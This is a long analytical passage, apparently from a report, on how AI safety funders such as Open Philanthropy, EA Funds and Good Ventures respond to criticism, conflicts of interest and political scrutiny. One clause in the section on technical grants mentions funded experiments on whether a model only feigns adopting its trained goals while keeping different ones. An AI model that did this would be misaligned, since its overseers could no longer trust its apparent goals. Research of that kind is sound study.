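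Williams was more willing to blame CAIP. He wrote that it had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lacked a clear direction, and that these problems contributed to two founding team members leaving early. People who knew the funders told him that these failings explained most of its trouble raising money, and he came to give them more weight. He still thought that funders demanded too much of advocacy groups. His account is more persuasive than Green-Lowe's because he acknowledged CAIP's failings despite sharing the disappointment.

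Green-Lowe said he would probably have accepted the refusals if a funder had named people CAIP had offended or explained why its proposals were unrealistic. He heard one specific objection, from an LTFF manager who worried that CAIP was blurring the distinction between ordinary AI failures and the danger of AI killing everyone. Green-Lowe disagreed and cited three articles in CAIP's defence. His response suggests that fuller explanations would produce more arguments as well as more acceptance, which may be one reason busy funders avoid giving them.

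Unexplained refusals do further harm because other donors treat them as judgments of quality. One reader of the appeal said he was inclined not to donate because the large funders had seen the same strong case and turned it down. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, had already warned against this inference in *lukeprog's Quick takes* in November 2024 (lukeprog, 2024). He wrote that people couldn't infer the reason for a refusal from the refusal itself, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often Open Philanthropy thought another funder would suit the project better. He also confirmed that its main donor, Good Ventures, did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. Even an excellent project could be turned down for that reason.

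### The reaction to "Democratising Risk"

When a funder refuses a grant without explanation, a researcher who has criticised that funder also cannot know whether the criticism was the reason. The best-known account of the fear that funders punish their critics is by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

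In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticised the dominant approach to studying human extinction, which they called techno-utopian. They wanted researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from the analysis of how it might happen, use newer methods of risk assessment, and involve a wider range of people. They also wanted the field's policy recommendations to be more democratic.

In the forum post announcing *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it and whether EA funders would then refuse to support them or their institutions. Some objectors had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars told the pair privately that criticising central figures in EA could lead to a loss of funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

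The authors said they did not know whether this fear was warranted. In the discussion below the post, one of them, evidently Cremer, wrote that they had asked the worried scholars for evidence and heard nothing convincing, and that her own experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. Her doubt is especially credible because she had an incentive to make the threat sound real.

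Other readers were also sceptical. One found it inconceivable that the Future of Humanity Institute, which had dozens of researchers and regular Open Philanthropy grants, would lose funding over a single paper. Another disagreed with much of the paper but thought it well within the normal range of academic dissent.

On this evidence, the pressure came from researchers who hoped for grants, not from the funder. Such pressure can still suppress criticism. A junior researcher's next job may depend on a senior colleague who is worried about funding, and that colleague may advise against publishing even if the funder would not have minded. An institute's steady grants don't rule this out, because criticism may harm the individual's career even when the institute keeps its funding.

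Cremer had also met one of EA's leaders, evidently William MacAskill, to discuss reforms, and afterwards sent suggestions for testing her claims about decentralised funding. By her account, he and his team showed no interest in following them up.

### Anonymous critics

Some critics avoid the risk by publishing anonymously. "Doing EA Better", a long essay posted in January 2023 by a group called ConcernedEAs, argued that the movement welcomes shallow criticism but discourages deeper criticism. When a reader asked for examples of work that fear had suppressed, the group replied that such work would be hard to find and pointed to "Democratising Risk" and its own essay, both of which had been published. Several commenters on the essay gave more relevant examples, saying they had kept quiet about particular issues because they were afraid of losing access to EA funding or spaces.

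Later that year, another anonymous group, Omega, argued that Redwood Research had produced disappointing research for the money it had received, mostly from Open Philanthropy. It also drew attention to Redwood's ties to Open Philanthropy, whose co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, sat on Redwood's board. Readers could check his board seat without knowing who Omega was. Omega's account of Redwood's working culture was harder to assess, because readers could not tell how the writers knew about it or whether they had a grievance.

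Anonymous critics can also ask simple questions that people with careers to protect may avoid. One forum user with a throwaway account asked whether Open Philanthropy had a public conflict-of-interest policy, as the Gates Foundation does, and urged it to publish any policy that existed only internally.

A participant in the discussion of Muehlhauser's 2024 post thought that criticising Open Philanthropy made it slightly harder to get money from Good Ventures, and that criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz in public made it much harder. He called this his "honest best guess" and gave no example of a grant lost this way. Muehlhauser later posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising AI companies, but these don't show what happens to a grantee who criticises the donor.

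### Why nobody knows how common the fear is

No published survey seems to have asked AI safety grantees or applicants whether they hold back criticism for fear of losing money. Personal accounts can't show how common this fear is. If 1,000 people depend on these funders and ten say anonymously that they are afraid, the total who are afraid could be ten or 600. The shortage of published criticism can't show it either, because people might be silent from fear, from lack of time or because they have no complaint.

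A survey could protect respondents even from the people running it. When asked whether they were afraid, each person would toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it came up heads, and answer truthfully if it came up tails. Nobody could tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin. But if 60 percent answered "yes", the coin would account for about 50 percentage points and truthful answers for the other 10. Since only about half the group answered truthfully, this would mean that about 20 percent of all respondents were afraid. The privacy makes the result less precise. With 200 respondents, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, enough to distinguish a rare fear from a widespread one but not much more.

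The survey would still not show whether the fear was justified. To find out, someone would have to compare the outcomes of later applications from critics and from similar people who had kept quiet. Even this comparison could make criticism look safer than it is, because people with other sources of income are more likely to speak out. Outsiders can find the published criticism and many of the grants, but only the funders have a list of the applications they rejected.

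## Investigations by journalists and political opponents

Politicians, rival companies and most journalists don't depend on AI safety funders for money, so they can criticise the funders without risking their income. Some can also obtain records that grant applicants never see. But they usually investigate who is influencing the government rather than whether the grants made AI safer, and many have interests of their own.

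### Politico on the Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in Congress. They were fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary in Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows. The three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had one. Another, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had recently unveiled plans for AI licensing.

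Horizon publishes its fellows' names, so readers could check many of these placements. Lazzaro called the influence covert. That seems too strong for jobs anyone could look up, though few people would have thought to ask who paid for them.

Politico also concluded from its interviews that the fellows were closely tied to a network that wanted Washington to concentrate on AI's long-term risks. It reported critics' fears that this would distract Congress from rules that would restrict companies sooner. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, AI researcher Deborah Raji argued to Politico that a licensing system would entrench existing monopolies because only a few companies could cope with it.

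Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in screening, training or placing fellows. He also said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they could set up their own organisation. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Open Philanthropy then gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. Horizon may well have chosen its fellows freely, but it knew that it depended on Open Philanthropy's money.

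Outsiders can't easily measure that dependence. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon. Good Ventures gave 39 percent of that money. Another 59 percent came through four charities that mostly pass on other people's donations, and the filings name those charities instead of the original donors.

The placements show that the fellows had access to lawmakers, but not that they changed any laws. A reporter could test this by comparing a bill's drafts before and after a fellow arrived, or by asking other staff in the office who had proposed each clause. Horizon's supporters have not shown whether the fellows changed laws either. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends the group partly because every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, but that measures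 the fellows' careers, not their effect on AI risk.

A second reporter found a similar pattern that month. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new policy groups with links to EA and put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk at more than $330 million. Matsakis gave her opinion that lawmakers also needed views from outside this circle in a separate part of the article, so readers could accept her facts about the money without agreeing that the groups had the wrong priorities.

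### RAND and the executive order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's spokesman replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share what it learns, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). The same month, the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was assigned under the order to study how to test AI models. The committee was worried about the influence of research from groups like RAND, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

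Open Philanthropy's own grant pages confirm that it gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. He used it for a policy training programme and for research to inform policymakers. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million on the same terms in October, the month Biden signed his executive order on AI. Because Matheny decided how to spend the money, Open Philanthropy had limited control over RAND's work, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether any of the money paid for work on the order.

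In September 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, its senior Republican. Cruz cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order, which required developers of powerful models to report to the government. He added that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress six weeks before it was issued. The overlap fits the claim that RAND shaped the order, but it would also fit if RAND and the White House had both taken the ideas from earlier debates. Only dated drafts could show which came first.

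Cruz asked RAND to name everyone who had worked on the order and every employee paid by another organisation for their work at RAND. The answers would have revealed more than any grants database. But his party was then in the minority, so he could not force RAND to reply without support from others.

The letter is less reliable about the funders. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz, and it had given money to OpenAI's nonprofit, not received any from OpenAI. He also told Matheny that he was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, but Anthropic says Matheny left it in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Matheny had been a member while RAND was advising on the order, so Cruz had a real conflict to complain about, but getting the date wrong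 weakened his case.

Neither Politico nor Cruz tried to find out whether the order made AI safer. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, after less than 15 months in force. A reviewer of the RAND grants would want to know what companies reported or changed in that time, and whether any of it lasted. Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND, with a further $6 million gift after another in July 2024, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists $2.5 million more in May 2025.

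The Washington Examiner obtained better evidence about an earlier period through freedom of information law. Its article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show how Matheny, while working in the White House, recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Washington policy research group. Matheny had founded CSET, and Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later supported.

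The same records show that the government reimbursed Georgetown University, where CSET is based, for Buchanan's salary, which weakens the most obvious accusation. Anthropic's support in 2025 also doesn't show that the company influenced a policy from years earlier. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner itself cautioned that donors often fund people who already agree with them. That is probably the best explanation, but such funding still gives rich donors more influence, because they can decide which experts have the time and standing to advise a government.

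### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Critics of the funders' ties to AI companies often begin with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, which the funder documented unusually well. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger partnership in response.

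Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from the partnership than from the work the grant would fund. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important. It also reasoned that a funder with a board seat could encourage safety research and respond to events. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

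The disclosure was full and prompt, but readers could not tell from it how much these relationships had affected the decision. OpenAI's staff had also reviewed the page before publication. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. It would have been reviewing the work of its own executive director. It does not seem to have published the deeper review.

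Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected to the grant within weeks. By his count, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, its real gain was Open Philanthropy's endorsement as an organisation that took safety seriously. Open Philanthropy had already partly answered this by listing greater legitimacy for safety research among the benefits it expected. The partnership could have made both safety research and OpenAI more respectable.

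Whether the grant reduced risk depends on what would have happened without it. A defender can argue that OpenAI had other donors and would have raised its next round sooner. But research results are unpredictable, and more money early on pays for more attempts before a laboratory has to impress investors. Karnofsky's influence on the board is just as hard to assess, because outsiders don't know what the other directors would have done without him. Critics can't answer either question from the grant page, though it gives them more information than they have about most of the funder's later grants.

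### Shares in Anthropic

The ties to Anthropic are newer and involve far more money. The Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended grants to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024, when the company said he was leaving to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy.

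In early 2025 Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna says in Forbes India's *Change agents* that they did this to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple and their foundation own no part of OpenAI. The transfer ended their personal stake in Anthropic's success, but a foundation holding the shares can still make more grants when the share price rises. Moskovitz had held his investment for about four years before the transfer, including when Politico reported on the Horizon fellows.

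On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation. He argued that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could not judge Anthropic independently because METR's funders depended on Anthropic's share price. He valued Good Ventures' Anthropic shares at more than $7.7 billion, said they made up most of its portfolio, and claimed that many of METR's funders would collapse if Anthropic did.

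The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which reported the claims without checking them. Forbes put the holding at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic, or $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Good Ventures had about $10 billion in late 2025, when the shares were worth roughly $500 million. A rough estimate from these public figures, assuming its other assets have not changed, is that the shares are now at most 45 percent of the total. Good Ventures would still have about $9.5 billion if they became worthless, so Bass's claim that METR's funders would collapse is implausible.

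Bass also wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says it refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for testing. A narrower version of his argument is stronger. If much of METR's money comes from Good Ventures, there is a serious conflict of interest, even if nobody ever mentions it. Good Ventures could lose about $385 million if a damning METR report cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent. That is more than five times the $71 million in new commitments that METR had announced over six months.

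Moskovitz replied that the foundation held all the shares and that they brought him no personal benefit. Berger added that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. These replies address private gain and legal ownership, but not how a grantmaker should fund evaluations of a company whose success would enlarge its main donor's budget.

### Accusations of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an article that strongly supports him. Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. In August 2026 Sacks compared a proposed body for testing models before release to the government offices where Americans queue for driving licences.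 He predicted that the body would slow the industry down and let China win.

Critics quoted by Politico in 2023 feared that AI safety donors would distract Congress from regulating companies, whereas Sacks thinks the movement wants too much regulation. Yet he and Raji agree that licensing would favour large companies. Their argument depends on how the rules are written. Tests costing $10 million a year would take 0.02 percent of revenue from a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, and 20 percent from one with $50 million. If the rules covered only the most powerful models, the smaller company might pay nothing. Readers can't tell from a list of donors which kind of rule those donors support.

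Much of the evidence from 2026 consists of lists of people's connections. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges that people connected to effective altruism (EA) planned a campaign to slow AI down, and cites past jobs, political donations and even accounts on EA's forum. But if 90 percent of prominent AI safety campaigners have such connections, a reporter will find them whether or not anyone coordinated the campaign. The connections are therefore almost no evidence of coordination, although they show how small the field is.

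Timing can be better evidence of coordination. When Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with human lives, three AI safety advocates shared his post within about 15 minutes. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that defends Sacks, reports that SFF had recommended more than $2 million in 2025 for one of their organisations and $516,000 for another. It concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. It also reports that the Wall Street Journal published its story on the resignation 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, so the advocates could have learned the news there.

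*The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026) is an example of how such claims can go further than the evidence. Ji originally wrote in the headline that ControlAI, a London campaign group, had drafted the Sanders bill. Ji corrected this because the sources said only that ControlAI had written a British bill and been consulted on the American one. Still, the sponsors' press materials did not mention ControlAI, whose only publicly named funder is Tallinn, and it is reasonable to ask why.

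### Subpoenas and undisclosed donors

In 2025, OpenAI used subpoenas to seek information about its critics, including who funded them. It was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its conversion into a more conventional company, and it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the conversion. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home, and that it demanded his private messages about a Californian AI safety law. The head of another group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for information about all of the group's funders.

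OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief in the case and that the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Both groups denied that he funded them. A party to a lawsuit can reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying supposedly independent organisations, but the demand for messages about a state law went well beyond that. Subpoenas can uncover information that public records leave out, but the company that receives it doesn't have to publish it. Subpoenas can also burden small nonprofits with legal costs, which could discourage criticism more effectively than the fear of displeasing a funder.

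Groups on both sides of the political fight over AI regulation have undisclosed donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported in April 2026 that Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to political committees. Public First Action's only named donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Build American AI, which supports the lighter rules preferred by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also keeps its donors secret, though it had not passed money to political committees.

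An anonymous donor to Build American AI could profit from weaker rules, just as an Anthropic shareholder could profit from rules that burden the company's rivals. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and his industry has money at stake in how the government treats AI companies. These interests make it harder to trust the critics' choice of what to investigate, though they don't make the critics' documents or arguments wrong. Anyone who demands full disclosure from Moskovitz should also demand it from his opponents' funders.

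Transformer has a conflict of interest too, because Coefficient Giving is its main funder. But it criticised the side closer to its funder for being secretive, which makes the criticism more credible.

### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Many more grants may soon depend on Anthropic's success. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Each held about 1.8 percent of the company, so together their pledges were worth nearly $38 billion at the $380 billion valuation of the time. If they kept the same shares, the pledges would be worth about $97 billion at the May valuation. The pledges are not legally binding, and not all of the money will go to AI safety.

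| Source of donations | Stake in an AI company | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | At most 0.8% of Anthropic | Up to $7.7B |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | About 1.8% each, with 80% of their wealth pledged | $97B pledged |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | Most of the foundation's $130B |

Critics worry that these donors will favour technical research that suits Anthropic's approach over campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. The donors may do so sincerely, since people who join a company to make AI safe probably believe in its strategy. Researchers hoping for their money could also become reluctant to criticise the company. The same concern applies on a larger scale to the OpenAI Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that much of the foundation's wealth exists only on paper, so its future grants depend heavily on OpenAI's value.

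The early evidence on Anthropic's staff is mixed. Some have given openly to political committees that support AI safeguards, which fits both sincere concern about AI and the accusation that Anthropic benefits from regulation. A better test will be whether the new donors fund groups that oppose Anthropic's plans and keep funding evaluators who publish bad news about its models. If the donors sold their shares before making grants, they would no longer have a financial interest, but they might still be loyal to the company, since the advisers in Moore's experiment favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee.

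## What the funders changed, and whether criticism caused it

Since 2023 the largest AI safety funder has more than tripled its technical grants, started recruiting people from politics and loosened its ties to a smaller fund. Critics had called for changes like these. But funders also change course because of new money, new managers or faster progress in AI, so the criticism may not have caused these changes.

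A critic has a strong claim to have caused a change if it passes four tests:

1. The change came after the criticism.
2. The change matched what the critic had asked for.
3. The funder said that the criticism was a reason for it.
4. No other explanation fits better.

When a funder makes a change that critics had asked for, the timing and the match are weak evidence on their own that criticism caused it, because critics ask for many things and funders change often. Suppose critics make 100 demands, and a funder would have met ten of them within two years anyway. If it meets 14 in that time, criticism caused four of the changes, so a change picked at random from the 14 has a 29 percent chance of being one that criticism caused.

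A funder's own account of a change can be misleading, because the funder may credit a critic to look open-minded or omit one to look as if it found the problem itself. GiveWell's contest for criticism of its models passes all four tests fairly well, because GiveWell staff said an outside critique of their deworming estimates helped inspire the contest. None of the larger changes at AI safety funders has such clear evidence that criticism caused it.

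### Technical grants at Open Philanthropy

From November 2022, Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical safety grants. In 2024 she decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possible arrival of transformative AI within a few years. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) explains that Open Philanthropy tried and failed to hire a senior outsider with long technical experience, and that Peter Favaloro took over the grants late that year. Berger put technical research commitments for 2024 at roughly $50 million and conceded that this was "too slow".

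By then an analyst had reported a steep fall in technical grants other than those for evaluations, and Ozzie Gooen had complained of too little support for technical work. Coefficient Giving now puts its 2024 total for technical safety at $46 million, while the analyst's count implied about $34 million. About $25 million of the $46 million went to benchmarks for AI agents, leaving about $21 million for everything else. This is twice what the analyst had projected for 2024 but half of the analyst's count for 2023. Unless the two used very different categories, the analyst was right that this funding fell but overstated by how much.

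The expansion began with a request for proposals in early 2025. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* invited applications in 21 research areas until 15 April. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered anything from quick payments for access to AI models to seed money for new organisations. Open Philanthropy also changed its approval process for this call so that staff could move faster. Technical safety giving reached $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

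The call came after the complaints, but planning for it began before them. When Favaloro replied to Gooen, he had already hired junior grantmakers and was planning the call. The failed search for a senior hire must have started even earlier, probably before the analyst's tally. Critics could have affected the size of the call, but Open Philanthropy was already trying to fix its staff shortage.

The new funding only partly matched what the critics asked for. Both wanted more technical funding and got it. The analyst also wanted less emphasis on testing AI systems and more on making them safe. Some of the 21 areas do this, such as research on removing dangerous knowledge from a model so that it cannot easily be restored. Others involve more testing, including experiments on whether a model only appears to adopt the goals it is trained toward while keeping different ones.

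Berger does not credit any critic. He blames the slow spending on the difficulty of hiring senior people and on disappointment with earlier technical grants, and admits that the funder was slow to see how AI progress was making technical research more valuable. The following year's letter says the funder recognized this in early 2025 and issued the call for proposals in response. But Favaloro's reply suggests that he was already planning the call in late 2024, before the realization that the letter says prompted it.

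New donors explain little of the increase. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $200 million through the funder in 2025, more than double their 2024 total. Their giving therefore rose by somewhat over $100 million across all causes, while technical safety grants rose by $111 million. To explain the increase, nearly all of the extra money would have had to go to technical safety, which is unlikely because these donors also support other work, including a $104 million fund to reduce lead poisoning. Better AI models, a larger team and a main donor willing to spend more are together enough to explain the increase.

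The critics may have had more influence on what the funder admitted. In March 2025, after the complaints, Berger called the old pace a mistake, which matches the complaints more closely than the call for proposals does. He could have described the new team without admitting this. But he doesn't explain in his letter why he admitted it, and he might have written the same thing if nobody had complained.

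### Political staff and grant procedures

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe wanted funders to hire people with experience in politics and traditional philanthropy, publish scoring criteria and explain their refusals. Open Philanthropy had begun the political hiring before he published his series. Berger wrote in a March letter that a Director of Government Relations would probably start within a month or so, and Michael Brownlie had the job by October.

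Coefficient Giving later advertised for more such people. It sought one or two people with a strong record of changing federal policy, whether from government, a think tank or an advocacy group, in *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, a notice with an October 2025 deadline. Applicants did not need grantmaking experience, although an adviser who chose to focus on grants could expect to direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving also advertised a strategic communications post, which closed in January 2026, and expected many of the best candidates to come from communications, advocacy or campaigns.

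Coefficient Giving widened its search in 2026. The people it sought in *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* included a political strategist who had run or funded issue campaigns. By the summer, it was building a separate US AI policy team under Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, it sought several grantmakers for that team who knew Washington and could contribute technical knowledge, help found new organisations or build political coalitions.

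These job notices closely match Green-Lowe's complaint about staff, but they show only whom the funder wanted to hire. Apart from Watney's appointment, they don't establish that people with political experience now choose the grants. They also don't show that Green-Lowe changed the funder's preferences. An earlier notice for a similar job that asked for a research background would be better evidence of that.

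Political events are a simpler explanation than criticism. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, a series of Senate forums produced no meaningful legislation, and a well-organised lobby against AI safety rules appeared. Berger admitted that he had not foreseen so much opposition. The funder's governance team also gave away more than $140 million in 2025 and said that it was short of people, not money. A funder in that position would probably look for political expertise even if no rejected applicant had complained. The $140 million covers research as well as advocacy, so it doesn't show whether advocates received a larger share, the change Green-Lowe most wanted.

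There is less evidence of hiring from traditional philanthropy. Liz Givens, Open Philanthropy's first Director of Partnerships, came from a senior fundraising job at Tipping Point Community, but she joined in December 2024 and works with donors. Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, is a closer match. He had led research, policy and grantmaking teams at Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit that studies anti-poverty programmes. Neither funder linked its appointment to criticism.

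On procedure, Coefficient Giving has moved further from what Green-Lowe proposed. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it closed its open call for AI governance projects on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding and filling important gaps. That may produce better projects, but it leaves less room for a published rubric, which works best when many applicants compete on the same terms and is harder to use on an organisation that the funder helped to design. According to the notice for Watney's team, the team also wants people who can form "holistic perspectives", which is close to the approach that Green-Lowe wanted rubrics to restrain. Neither notice mentions scoring criteria or fuller feedback for applicants, but this is weak evidence that nothing changed, because a funder might not announce such reforms in these notices.

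The fund that replaced the LTFF has promised more. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* commits it to reply to applicants quickly, report how long replies take and include confidential grants in its published totals. These promises came after GWWC criticised the LTFF in 2023 for slow replies and thin records, and they address the same problems. But the announcement doesn't mention GWWC, and it attributes the decision to employ a full-time team to the success of EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund after its head went full-time. The new fund said it wouldn't set a target for response times until it was confident of meeting one, and asked people to judge it by its reports instead of its announcement.

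### The separation of EA Funds from Open Philanthropy

In 2023 a few people connected EA Funds to its largest donor, Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF and Max Daniel chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supports projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. Both also worked at Open Philanthropy under Claire Zabel. Zabel sat on the board of the British charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, on strategy and daily problems. The Open Philanthropy staff who worked for the funds did so as volunteers, so the funds depended on Open Philanthropy for money and for some of their labour.

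*EA Funds organisational update* disclosed that Open Philanthropy had provided a large part of both funds' budgets over the previous year and all of the money for EA Funds' operations, which cost about $700,000 a year. In May 2023 alone, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.37 million for EA Funds, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)*. An applicant who went to the LTFF after falling out with Open Philanthropy could therefore have found that an Open Philanthropy employee chaired it.

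Under the separation, both chairs would step down, and EA Funds said it was unlikely to let an Open Philanthropy employee chair a fund again. It did not firmly commit to this, and the statement did not cover other fund managers. Instead of meeting with Zabel, Parikh would meet with a board member from outside Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with a matching offer. For six months, it would add $2 for every $1 others gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund.

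| | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Good grants it could make in six months | $6.0M | $4.8M |
| Donations expected without extra fundraising | $0.72M | $0.40M |
| Match on those donations | $1.44M | $0.80M |
| Expected shortfall | $3.84M | $3.60M |
| Match used by 21 December 2023 | $3.5M | $1.3M |

Donors responded faster than EA Funds had expected. By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million and the EAIF about $500,000, before matching, according to Linch (2023), who handled public communications for EA Funds. The LTFF used up its match by late December, when the EAIF still had most of its match to claim and a little over a month to do so. Because donors preferred the LTFF, it received $2.2 million more from Open Philanthropy than the EAIF did. Under equal fixed grants, that preference would not have affected how Open Philanthropy's money was split.

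But matching did not make the funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's money in the short term. Two thirds of every matched sum came from Open Philanthropy, compared with about 40 percent of the LTFF's money historically. The funds also had to keep operating broadly as before to qualify, so a new chair who wanted a very different strategy might have lost the match. Zabel excluded the field's biggest donors from the match because matching their gifts could have made the funds depend on them even more. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended another $5.03 million that month for the two funds' grants and for operating expenses. The record doesn't show whether this included the match, but Open Philanthropy was still helping to pay for operations four months after the announcement.

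Parikh hoped that separating would make projects less reliant on one funder, make people feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and let EA Funds support work Open Philanthropy thought less promising. He also wanted more diverse perspectives among grantmakers and less risk that either organisation's actions would harm the other. When a reader asked how he would ensure more diverse perspectives, he first replied that there were no explicit plans for it. He later withdrew that statement, saying he had misunderstood the question, but he still did not intend to steer deliberately away from Open Philanthropy's views.

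The case for crediting critics is stronger here than for the technical grants. Cremer and Kemp described in 2021 how researchers feared offending Open Philanthropy, and one aim of the later separation was to make people more willing to disagree with it. But Parikh traced the idea to the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, after which Open Philanthropy's staff approached him with proposed steps. Losing the other large funder made a more independent LTFF more valuable, which explains the timing better than a 2021 essay does. Critics may have helped staff see the problem, though neither organisation credited them.

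The staffing changes made EA Funds more independent of Open Philanthropy, much as GWWC's withdrawal from Longview's communications separated an evaluator from a fund it had helped create. They did less to help people who were afraid of EA Funds itself. In a comment on the announcement, someone who had decided to close a group called AI Safety Support wrote that dealing with EA Funds was a significant part of the reason, and that they might one day "find the courage" to say more in public. EA Funds replied by inviting them to share feedback privately.

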